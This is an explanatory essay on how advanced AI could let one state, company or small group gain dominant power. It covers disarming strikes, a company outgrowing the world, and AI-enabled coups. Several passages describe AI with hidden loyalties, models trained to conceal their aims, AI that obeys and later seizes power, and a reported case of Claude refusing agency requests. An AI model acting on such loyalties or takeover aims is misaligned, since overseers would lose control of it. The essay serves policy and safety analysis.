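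Disputes with suppliers could also prevent a government from using AI as it wishes, even if the world's best AI is within its borders. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, but it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Anthropic makes the opposite claim about speed in its paper on competition with China, saying that a government could field a new capability in autonomous targeting, swarm coordination or finding software vulnerabilities "in weeks, not years". It also says that the Chinese armed forces are already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating unmanned vehicles. Anthropic was arguing for tighter chip controls, and a faster military threat strengthens that case. The Cipher Brief relied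 mainly on practitioners' opinions, so neither source has measurements that settle the question.

Both could be right about different weapons. An AI system that finds software vulnerabilities runs on ordinary computers, and its operators can use it as soon as it works. Defenders can move quickly too. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But finding submarines or intercepting missiles requires large amounts of new equipment, and Mazarr expects many advantages from AI to take years because people must test discoveries and manufacture products.

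This evidence comes from organisations that still rely on people. Far more capable AI could do much of the work of connecting systems, writing software and training operators, and a government in a hurry could drop some of its rules about authority and accountability. Testing would be harder to skip. A disarming strike on 110 weapons might need a 99.9 per cent chance of eliminating each one to have a 90 per cent chance of eliminating them all, and few commanders would trust an untested system to be that reliable.

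### Dominance without a disarming strike

A leader might not need to destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons if it could make those rivals give way without a nuclear war. Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, with which the United States would almost certainly achieve its aims, from an "overwhelming strategic advantage", with which it could do so with almost no losses of its own. A leader with only a decisive advantage might be sure of winning a war but still lose several cities. That risk would make its threats less believable and make it easier for its rivals to refuse its demands.

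A leader with subnuclear dominance could still coerce a rival a good deal. It might be able to sink the rival's ships, blind its satellites or shut down its factories with cyberattacks. The rival could threaten a nuclear response, but launching one would mean its own destruction, so the threat would be most believable when the state's survival was at stake. A patient leader could keep each demand below that level. It might first tell the rival to abandon an ally, then to accept inspectors in its data centres, then to limit its chips.

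The rival would probably see that these demands were leading toward its disarmament. It would have reason to refuse early, because each concession would leave it weaker when the next demand came. It could also announce that it would treat inspections or limits on its armed forces as a threat to its survival. Such coercion might win the leader a great deal of influence but stop well short of disarming the rival. Even when the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, they brought it little influence in negotiations.

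In May 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the United States and China would establish a protocol to keep the most powerful AI models away from non-state groups. The Cipher Brief quotes him as saying that the talks were possible because the United States was in the lead. If he was right, a lead of several months was enough to start talks about a danger that both countries wanted to avoid, which is far less than making China obey the United States.

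In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner suggested that the United States should offer China and other adversaries a larger bargain once it was clearly going to win. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept a system that stopped the spread of dangerous AI. The United States might then be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, but the arrangement would fall short of a singleton as long as the other states governed themselves.

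China would have to believe that the United States would keep its promise even if nobody could punish it for breaking it. Delaney suggests that American developers could train their AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build another AI without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also need a way to check that the AI had the rule. Without one, China might attack while it still could, which is the last-ditch sabotage that Aschenbrenner wanted his deal to prevent.

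Missile defence is another route. If the leader could stop nearly every warhead, it would not have to find the submarines that carried them or resort to the horror of a nuclear first strike, and it could use its superior conventional forces with much less fear of nuclear retaliation. But the defence would have to be extremely good, because one that stopped 99 per cent of a rival's thousand warheads would still let about ten through.

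The same defence would be much more effective after a first strike. If the strike had destroyed all but ten of the rival's warheads, the defence would have about a 90 per cent chance of stopping all ten. A rival would therefore have good reason to see even a purely defensive system as preparation for an attack. Thousands of interceptors and the sensors to guide them would be hard to build in secret, so the rival could add missiles, develop other ways of delivering warheads or threaten war before the system was ready. Robot factories might give the rival less time to respond, but governments would probably notice the factories too.

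Any of these routes could leave either many people or only a few in control. A coalition of democracies might run the missile defences jointly. But in the United States the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and if AI replaced much of the army, a ruler who could command that AI might need few other people.

A successful strike might take hours, but keeping rivals from rearming would take much longer. The defeated states would still have scientists who knew how to build nuclear weapons, so the winner would have to keep inspecting allies as well as enemies, which the United States never attempted in the 1940s. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime "unshakable". If AI could also monitor the whole world this closely, it would remove one of the main reasons to expect rivals to rearm. Without such monitoring, any country that had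 hidden a few warheads could threaten to use them against the inspectors' home cities.

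## A single AI company gains control

A government that wanted to defeat its rivals with AI would probably need a private company to build it, and the company's leaders might have ambitions of their own. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks it unlikely but plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. His colleague Rose Hadshar describes a slower route, in which the owners of a few AI companies come to decide policy while elections continue. Either way, the companies would have to win over, weaken or evade the government of the country where they operate. In 2026 the American government barred an AI company from military work after it refused the Pentagon's terms, and two courts disagreed about whether that was lawful.

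### Outgrowing the world within nine months

The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might gain a temporary lead by being first to automate AI research, then extend it by buying most of the world's AI chips. Investors would want to fund the company with the best products, and its better software would let it earn more from each chip than its rivals. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its competitors. To keep the monopoly for months or years, it would have to fight off antitrust cases and persuade the government that any disruption would damage the economy.

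If the company succeeded, it would control nearly all the world's cognitive work, because AI would by then do far more of this work than people. But the company would also need factories, machines and robots. Davidson estimates the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual world output of about $100 trillion. A company that spent $1 trillion a year on equipment would take 400 years to buy that much. It would instead have to build robots and factories that could build more of themselves, and do so before a rival caught up.

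Davidson generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and then has nine months before its monopoly ends. If the capital doubles every month, the company ends up with more than everyone else combined:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

But he had estimated that physical capital would double only about once a year after AGI. At that pace, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. It would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything.

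Davidson later decided that he had been too pessimistic about the company's chances. In the online discussion of his Forethought article, a reader asked why he had used the doubling time just after AGI, even though the AI would keep improving. Davidson replied that he had expected factories to improve mainly through experience, so other countries, with their larger stock of capital, would gain more experience than the company once they had AGI and would overtake it. He now thinks the company's deadline comes later, when the software intelligence explosion has ended and rivals have caught up with its AI. Until then the company would have much better AI than anyone else and more time to experiment with robots before it needed them to double every month.

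In the version he finds most plausible, the company has a six-month lead and about $250 billion of physical capital. Its robots double in number every month at the end of the software explosion, and faster after that. The table compares this version with his original example.

| Starting capital | Doubling time | Length of lead | Time needed to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 year | 9 months | 8.6 years |
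| $1 trillion | 1 month | 9 months | 8.6 months |
| $1 trillion | 2.4 months, then shorter | 9 months | 9 months |
| $250 billion | 1 month | 6 months | 10.6 months |
| $250 billion | 1 month, then shorter | 6 months | 4 months |

Where the doubling time gets shorter, it halves over every three doublings, a rate that the same reader suggested. With this acceleration, the smaller company passes $400 trillion before its lead runs out, instead of reaching only $16 trillion, but its capital must by then be doubling in less than three days. Davidson says he would still bet against the company.

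Kokotajlo is more confident and argues that a company could outgrow the world by trading with it. The company would sell profitable products, spend the money on raw materials and labour, and use these to build new industrial technology that it kept for itself. Once its robots could sustain their own economy, it would no longer need the money. In the same Forethought discussion, he gave a 5 to 50 per cent chance that superintelligent AI could design and build something like self-replicating nanobots in under three months. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 per cent.

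Kokotajlo's main reason is that nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution would have sounded just as far-fetched to people beforehand, and human researchers achieved both without AI. This is a good reason not to dismiss the idea, but it gives little evidence of how fast a factory can copy itself. His argument is stronger when he measures capital by its usefulness for further growth. Much of the world's $400 trillion would be little use for making robots, so the company might not need to match all of it.

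Davidson also thinks a company has one advantage over a country. The company can refuse any sale that would help a rival, whereas a government would have to stop many competing firms from making such sales.

### Competitors, suppliers and money

No AI company in 2026 was close to a monopoly. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models are usually about seven months behind American ones. The leading American company's lead over its closest competitor can't be longer than its lead over the best Chinese developer, and is probably shorter because it has American competitors too. In his 2025 exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson suggested a lead of about three months, based on recent trends. Several of the best Chinese models are also free to download, so a company seeking a monopoly could not buy them up or have them withdrawn.

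These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours article *Extreme power concentration* points out that companies already use some models without releasing them, and might restrict access further if the models became more dangerous. A company that automated its research in private could therefore be further ahead than anyone outside knew.

The company would also need a lot of money. According to the same article, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output, which would be about $1 trillion on Davidson's figures. The starting capital in his original example therefore exceeds any company's annual revenue. A company could more plausibly raise the $250 billion in his later version, especially if investors expected it to dominate the economy.

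Suppliers such as the chip-machine maker ASML would be harder to bypass, because they could demand a large share of the gains or wait to deal with a rival. Kokotajlo thinks the company might buy ASML, hire its employees or pay its suppliers to work for the company instead. Davidson answers that ASML keeps its secrets in its employees' heads and on offline computers, and that it built its factories from many years of its suppliers' output. Replacing ASML would take many months, too long for a company with a six-month lead. An AI developer that rents its computers also needs a cloud provider's cooperation, and a new data centre can't open until someone supplies it with electricity.

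Davidson concedes that his reply would fail if the company could stop anyone else from building superintelligence for years, for instance through sabotage, because ASML would then have no second customer to wait for. Kokotajlo expects that a company with superintelligence would look for ways to do this, legal or not. But the company would probably have to begin the sabotage in the few months before its rivals caught up, and governments would have good reason to treat it as a crime.

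### Oligarchy without a coup

A company might come to run a country without outgrowing the rest of the world's economy, and perhaps without an intelligence explosion. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described how this could happen in the United States. In this scenario, political parties use AI made by large technology companies to help choose their candidates, and the AI favours candidates who approve of the companies' actions. Few people have jobs, so the candidates compete to offer voters the most generous benefits. Voters are getting richer and accept this arrangement, while a small group of owners decides foreign policy, investment and much of what people read.

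Her argument starts from the value of human work. Anyone who wants to run Amazon or invade a country today needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse, as workers do when they strike. If AI could do all their work, they would lose this leverage, and the owners of AI would gain a workforce that is easier to expand. A billionaire who hires people has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to join and manage an organisation that gets less efficient as it grows. With AI, he could buy more chips and run more copies of it.

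Governments would also come to depend on AI companies for their revenue. Hadshar compares this to the "resource curse", in which states that depend on oil or diamonds tend to neglect or exploit their people, whose taxes they don't need. Norway is rich in oil but still democratic. This may be because it had strong institutions before the oil money arrived, which would be encouraging for other democracies, or because it depends less on oil. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. She expects that almost all government revenue will eventually come from AI.

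The comparison supports only part of her story. Oil money in the Gulf has strengthened the ruling families, who control the oil, rather than private companies. It is better evidence that a government could stop listening to its citizens than that it would start obeying its largest taxpayer. To make a government obey, the company would need to be able to withhold something the government could not seize, such as the work of AI systems that only the company knew how to run.

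Control over information could also help a company gain control. Hadshar expects people to learn about the world increasingly through AI assistants, because events will move too fast to follow without them. She worries more about journalists and judges, whose job is to notice abuses, than about the general public. If their AI slightly favoured the company that made it, they might miss what the company was doing. The AI's owners would also understand events better than everybody else, because they would have better AI.

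*Extreme power concentration* combines these forces in a fictional scenario. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The American government, afraid of China, places all AI development under a nine-seat council of officials and executives, with three seats for Apex. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president tries to stop Apex from merging with a competitor, but he gives up when the council's economic models, which run on Apex's AI, predict collapse. By 2035 the American economy has tripled in size while other economies have stagnated, and Apex's AI drafts most of the council's proposals.

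An economy that tripled in six years would grow by about 20 per cent a year, which is very fast but much slower than doubling every month. If the United States began with a quarter of world output and other economies did not grow, it would end with half. At that point Apex would dominate American policy, but the United States would still have to outgrow or coerce the other countries before the company's executives ruled the world.

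### Who would object

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, doubted that people would let this happen. She argued that pensioners and unemployed people already vote without contributing much to the economy, and that groups that fought for the vote would not give it up. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep their votes, but thought those votes might stop affecting important decisions, as in Russia. She also noted that most people do not live in democracies, so the idea that everyone deserves a say is less widespread than it may seem in rich countries.

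Qureshi's strongest point was that almost everybody would lose if one company took control, including competing companies and most of today's rich and powerful. Hadshar replied that these people might be distracted by unemployment or the threat of war. They might also fail to tell ordinary lobbying from a permanent loss of power, or accept a share of the profits and stop worrying. She gives reasons why opposition might fail, but little evidence that it would. A slower change would give opponents more time to organise, and people whose manual work AI couldn't yet do might become more powerful for a while.

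Readers might also distrust what an AI system tells them about its maker. Hadshar accepts that glaring bias would put people off using AI, but worries more about bias too slight to notice. Qureshi cited research finding that most people still get their news from established outlets and are harder to mislead than many fear. Hadshar claims only that AI might make things worse, and *Extreme power concentration* calls control over information the least studied part of the argument.

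Like Bostrom, Hadshar points out that a regime ruling the whole world would have no foreign rivals to bring it down. She is nonetheless sceptical of claims that anyone's rule would last forever.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The specialists rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5. "Power centralization" scored 3.47, just below the highest score of 3.49.

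On average, the experts who rated this risk gave an 18 per cent chance (95 per cent confidence interval: 12.1 to 24.8 per cent) that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the figure fell to 11 per cent. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included power centralization, and only weapons and cyberattacks came up more often.

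None of this is a forecast of a singleton, because the category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than $100 billion in losses, a million deaths, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of world output, so an expert could expect such a catastrophe without expecting anyone to take over a country. The experts also judged suppliers of computing power, cloud services and data to be less vulnerable to most AI risks than AI developers are, which fits Davidson's view that a developer could not easily push its suppliers aside.

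### The government's powers over AI companies

Factories that could outproduce the world could also make weapons, so Davidson expects the government to have strong reasons to intervene before a company builds them. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best recent test of what a government can do to an AI company.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two sides then failed to agree on how the armed forces could use Claude, Anthropic's AI. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, used two laws to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which let his department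 keep contractors from using its products in military work.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August a judge in California ruled against the Pentagon under one of the laws, calling its action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision under the other law by two votes to one.

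Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority in Washington therefore thought it didn't matter whether Anthropic meant any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The Pentagon feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during a real operation, and the majority found this fear reasonable.

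In November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported that Anthropic had challenged the D.C. Circuit ruling that upheld its designation as a supply chain risk. If the ruling stands, the government may be able to exclude any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its plans, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*.

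This power is considerable, but it would not stop a company from outgrowing the world. Anthropic lost a customer and some of that customer's contractors because of it, but kept selling to others and had the leading public model in November. The Pentagon could also turn to other developers. If one company had a monopoly on the best AI, the armed forces could exclude it only by accepting worse AI than they might need in a war.

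The courts were also slow compared with the events Davidson imagines. Nearly seven months passed between Hegseth's decision and the appeals ruling. If a company's capital had doubled every month over that time, it would have grown about a hundredfold.

The government has stronger powers than its choice of suppliers, and some work faster. Export controls led Anthropic to shut off two of its models in June 2026. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies put defence orders first. Courts can break up a monopoly under antitrust law, but the government's case against Google's search business took almost four years to reach a ruling that the company had broken the law. Nationalisation would be the most drastic step, and a president might not be able to take it alone. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled within two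 months that he had no authority to do so. Congress could pass a law allowing nationalisation, unless the company had already persuaded enough members to oppose it.

Using these powers against a company could also help government officials seize power. Anthropic was trying to restrict autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, both of which would be useful to a government trying to escape democratic control. *Extreme power concentration* warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

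### Why a company would probably need a state

A company's offices, factories and data centres are all in countries whose police and soldiers can enter them. To rule alone, the company would need a force that could defeat those police and soldiers. Hadshar thinks a company could build a robot army quickly and secretly only after a very large intelligence explosion.

The company would then have to deal with foreign governments. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either, largely because both have nuclear weapons. A company without nuclear weapons would be in an even weaker position. Davidson agreed that his article should have addressed this, but replied that such a large economic lead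 would probably bring technology that could remove a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Another participant added that the country or company in the lead could eventually have most of its industry in space, where a nuclear attack on its home country would do it little harm.

The East India Company is the nearest historical precedent. It was wealthy and ruled much of India with its own army, but it remained subject to the British state, which had given it its powers by charter. The state took over the company's territory in 1858, after a rebellion.

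An AI company might be more likely to gain control if it worked with its government. Kokotajlo finds it all too plausible that the leading company would propose combining every American developer's computers in one project to beat China. The terms would put that company's executives in charge, or have its AI run on most of the computers. The company would gain its competitors' chips without buying them, and the government would protect it from lawsuits and foreign attack. Davidson also thinks a single project would have a better chance of outgrowing the rest of the world if it had a monopoly in the United States and the government's support.

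Hadshar thinks a handful of executives and officials on the project's central committee might then make the biggest decisions. They would form a singleton only if they acted as one authority and could stop every other country from challenging them. They might also turn on one another. The executives would understand the AI better and could try to make it secretly loyal to them, while the officials would command the army and could change the law. The officials' advantage would shrink as AI took over soldiers' work, so they would have reason to remove the executives before that happened.

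## A ruler or a small group takes the leading state

Officials or executives who wanted to seize a government today would need thousands of people to help them or at least stand aside. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this need and let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes a state, relying on AI in place of human supporters. The country that leads in AI would be the most valuable one to seize, but its new rulers would still have to deal with every other country. The plotters would also need AI systems that obeyed them, and some developers now train their systems to refuse orders to help seize power.

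### Why rulers need other people

Every ruler depends on soldiers and police to carry out orders, officials to collect taxes, and workers to produce food and electricity, and any of them can refuse. In 1973 the two most senior officials in the American Justice Department left their posts rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor who was investigating him. The next official in line carried out the order, so a refusal protects the public only if the ruler can't find someone else who will obey.

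Selectorate theory describes what a ruler must give in return for this help. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. A ruler can buy the loyalty of a small coalition with money and posts, but public goods such as roads and safe streets are a cheaper way to keep the support of a large one.

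Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year for private rewards. A coalition of 1,000 people would get $1 million each, while a coalition of 10 million would get $100 each. Members of the small coalition also have good reason to stay loyal. If a challenger would choose 1,000 supporters at random from 100,000 eligible people, a deserter would have only a 1 per cent chance of a place in the new coalition. But the ruler must keep paying the 1,000, and they could still abandon him together. If AI did their work, he could stop paying them, and he would have no political reason to provide anything for anyone else.

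Plotters who command some soldiers also need the other soldiers not to resist. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which describes a military coup as a coordination problem. Soldiers don't want to fight their own countrymen and want to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do.

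Suppose an army has ten commanders, seven of whom prefer the existing government, and each will back whichever side he expects most of the others to back. As long as they all expect the government to survive, even the three who dislike it stay loyal. If they all come to believe that a coup has already succeeded, all ten accept it, including the seven who would rather have stopped it.

A few soldiers can overthrow a government if far more people accept the result. Davidson and colleagues cite coups in which 150 soldiers removed the president of Gabon, 60 removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and ten carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. These figures count only the active participants. France reversed the Gabon coup within days by sending troops to restore the president.

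More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but few of them were in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the law. Davidson thinks these countries are less secure against an executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power. His main example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades.

### Obedient systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

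*AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three developments that could make human supporters unnecessary. In the first, AI systems take over jobs in the army or the civil service and are openly loyal to whoever holds the top office. Armed forces today design their AI to follow instructions and rely on human operators to ensure those instructions are legal. If robots replaced the operators as well as the soldiers, a president could argue that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. Davidson said on AXRP that American law as written might allow this, although the Constitution was clearly intended to limit a president's control over the army. He thinks such an army could be enough for a coup by itself.

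A government might adopt such systems without wanting a coup. Automation saves money, a rival country may be automating too, and a war would leave little time for testing. It is also hard to say exactly when a machine should disobey its lawful commander. During a constitutional crisis, for example, the president, the legislature and the courts may disagree about what the law requires.

The second development is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution but secretly serves someone else. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company would be most likely to benefit. If AI had replaced most of the company's researchers, few people would be watching how it built the next generation of systems. The government might later buy some of those systems. In experiments, researchers have trained models to conceal their aims, but the deception was basic and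 easy to discover. The training also took a lot of technical work, which would be hard to hide inside a company today.

Nobody knows whether detection will keep up. Auditors may get better tools, and they can test an AI system far more thoroughly than they could test a human official. But they may have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or too little access to the system and its training data.

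In the third development, a few people get exclusive use of the best AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. The report gives a 40 per cent chance that the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated will bring as much progress as three years did before. In that case, executives or officials who kept the newest systems to themselves for a few months would have far better advice on strategy, law and persuasion than their opponents.

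Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough for a coup. He expects that people with it would mainly use it to get loyal AI adopted elsewhere. He also thinks strategic planning may improve later than coding and mathematics, because programmers can check code automatically, while a political plan's results may take years to appear and have many causes.

The number of companies near the front has also grown. Only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than 20 have done so since. The paper still predicts fewer companies at the very front, because each new generation of models costs much more to develop.

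As far as Davidson knows, no company that makes advanced weapons has used them to seize power in its own country. He says this is because soldiers have to operate the weapons, and because an army buys from several manufacturers, who would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one company's AI designed most of these weapons, several manufacturers would no longer have to conspire.

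### How many AI workers one company could run by 2030

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 one company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers. They start from a projection by Epoch AI that the largest AI company will have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company would achieve about 40 per cent of that in practice:

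10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³ operations a second

They divide this by estimates of how much computation a human brain does, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. An AI system can also work 8,760 hours a year, nearly five times as many as the average American worker.

| Operations per second for one AI worker | Copies running at once | Equivalent number of human workers |
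|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion |

The company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and never stopped would do 30 working days of thinking every day.

The world employs the equivalent of about 20 million full-time researchers. The company would have 2,500 times that number at the top of the range and a quarter of it at the bottom. Even a quarter would be extraordinary for one company, but it would not give the company the overwhelming superiority the report describes. The report favours the upper end because its authors expect AI to become more efficient than the brain.

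The calculation assumes that AI gets as much out of each operation as a top human expert does, which is the main point a sceptic would dispute. It also assumes that the company uses all its chips for its own purposes, although it would normally need many of them to serve paying customers.

The estimate covers only mental work. The report cites a rough figure of $18 an hour for running a humanoid robot, which mass production might reduce to less than $1. A company with enough chips could start a million more copies of an AI system in an afternoon, but replacing an army would take much longer because somebody would first have to build the robots.

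### How few people could be in control

If AI could do every job that keeps a ruler in power, one person could control a state alone. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader who needed human allies during a coup could later replace them with AI. An autocrat might reach the same position without a coup, by gradually automating the party, police and army he depends on.

Many people would have to help before that point, but none of them would have to agree to a coup, and they might not know they were making one possible. Legislators would vote for the budget, generals would order the robots, and engineers would install them, all for ordinary reasons such as cost or national defence. By the time a leader attempted a coup, they would already have given up the jobs in which they could have refused to take part.

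Allies who knew the plan would have reason to worry. If five people seized a state together, they would have to decide whether the AI should obey a majority of them, all five acting together or just one of them. Whoever could change that rule might not need the other four. Some people might refuse to join because of this, but others might join hoping to be the one left in control.

A plotter might not need to automate the whole army. Davidson told AXRP that it could be enough if 10 per cent of the military AI obeyed the plotter and the rest did nothing during a crisis. This extends Singh's argument to machines, which might behave differently from soldiers. Human commanders accept a coup partly because they fear being on the losing side. A robot without that fear would have no reason to join the apparent winner, and rumours of defeat might not stop one trained to defend the legal government.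 But thousands of identical robots would probably all act the same way, so the outcome could depend on one design decision instead of the separate judgements of many officers.

A ruler would also need to keep the country running after the coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back, unable to govern without the rest of society's cooperation. AI might eventually replace the people who refused to cooperate. But farms, hospitals and power stations employ many more people than a few battalions do, and a ruler might control a robot army years before he could do without human nurses and electricians. During those years strikes could still hurt him, although the strikers would face robot soldiers that never changed sides.

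### From one state to the whole world

Taking over a state and taking over the world are separate steps. After a coup in the United States, for instance, China and Russia would still have their nuclear weapons, and chipmakers would still depend on ASML. Davidson and colleagues list several means of dominating other countries, such as new weapons and faster growth. These would be open to any government with superintelligence, democratic or not.

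A coup would remove some obstacles at home, since a dictator could block technology exports or threaten war without needing the consent of voters or a divided cabinet.

A coup could make it harder for the leading state to gain control abroad. The United States would pass half of world output soonest with allies such as Japan and the European Union, which might leave an alliance with a dictator. Rival governments would have a stronger motive to sabotage the country's data centres, or to threaten war, if they thought one person was about to control everything. They would find it harder to respond to a slow executive coup, because there might never be a clear moment to act.

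The paper acknowledges that if the plotters controlled only one state, other countries could stop them from making their rule permanent. A coup would therefore have more effect on how many people controlled a singleton than on whether one could form.

The two steps could also happen in the opposite order. A democratic country might first gain power over the rest of the world, and a small group might then take over its government. No foreign power would be left to intervene, as France did in Gabon, or to shelter the opposition. So a country that meant to use its dominance well would need its strongest protection against a coup once it had defeated its rivals.

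### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Some historical conquests suggest that a small force can take the second step too. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the Inca Empire with fewer than 200 men. Between 1510 and 1515 the Portuguese governor Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the most important ports in the Indian Ocean trade, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

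In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue that a military takeover doesn't require the attacker to be stronger than everyone it conquers put together. Cortés was nowhere near that strong, but he succeeded by taking the emperor Moctezuma hostage and turning the region's peoples against one another. Kokotajlo was thinking of a takeover by AI, but the conquerors in his examples were people, so the lesson might apply even better to people who use AI.

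Oxford University Press (2021) describes the popular story of a small, heroic band of Spaniards as a myth that grew out of European and Euro-American accounts. It emphasises the role of the Tlaxcaltecs, who became allies of the Spaniards after the Spaniards entered their territory in September 1519. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a history textbook, Cortés led about 1,000 Spaniards and 75,000 native warriors in the final campaign of 1521, so Spaniards made up little more than 1 per cent of the army. Smallpox had also devastated the besieged city.

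Kokotajlo later read more of the history and kept his overall view. The many allies are consistent with his argument, part of which is that a small group can win by directing other people's forces. But the case shows that the few people who ended up in control needed tens of thousands of others to get there. Someone who had seized the leading state might similarly recruit foreign governments against one another, but those governments would know what happened to the peoples who helped Spain.

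The three men are also a biased sample, because people remember the expeditions that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 Spaniards into Florida with much the same weapons as Cortés, and only four reached Mexico alive. Afonso's victories were more limited than those of the other two. The Portuguese controlled ports and taxed the ships that used them, but local rulers still governed the interior of India and most of the people around the Portuguese. A singleton would need to control much more than the main points of trade.

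### Whether the AI would obey

All of this depends on AI doing what the plotters tell it, and developers could train it to refuse. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids them to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme control over a society, an army or an economy. It compares Claude to one of the many people whose cooperation such seizures have always required. Since September 2025, OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has ruled out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes. These prohibitions would cover several steps in an executive coup.

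If every capable AI system reliably followed such rules, AI would make coups harder, since a machine can't be bribed or frightened. However, training doesn't always produce the behaviour that developers set out in their rules. The rules may also not apply to every model. Anthropic's constitution, for example, covers its general-purpose models but not all those it trains for special purposes. Davidson and colleagues note that developers also keep versions with few restrictions for research. The model the public uses might therefore refuse to help with a coup while another version inside the company complied.

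Requiring AI to obey the law would protect least against an executive coup, because a leader who controlled the legislature could change the law first, and each step might then be legal. To resist the coup, the AI would have to judge whether the whole process was legitimate, and many people would be uncomfortable with AI making such judgements about elected governments.

Plotters would also struggle to predict what the AI would do. Davidson and colleagues think armed forces are unlikely to train robots specifically for coups, and more likely to deploy robots that have never encountered the question. Such robots might or might not obey an illegal order. A general who is unsure about his officers can at least ask a few privately, although he takes a risk each time. This uncertainty should discourage cautious plotters, unless they have better AI to help predict the robots' behavior.

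The AI might also obey at first and later take power for itself. Davidson told AXRP that a president who knew his AI had aims of its own would be unwise to give it an army. If the AI only appeared loyal, he might seize power with its help and then lose power to it. A human coup could therefore succeed before anyone had solved the problem of controlling AI, but lasting human rule would require a solution.

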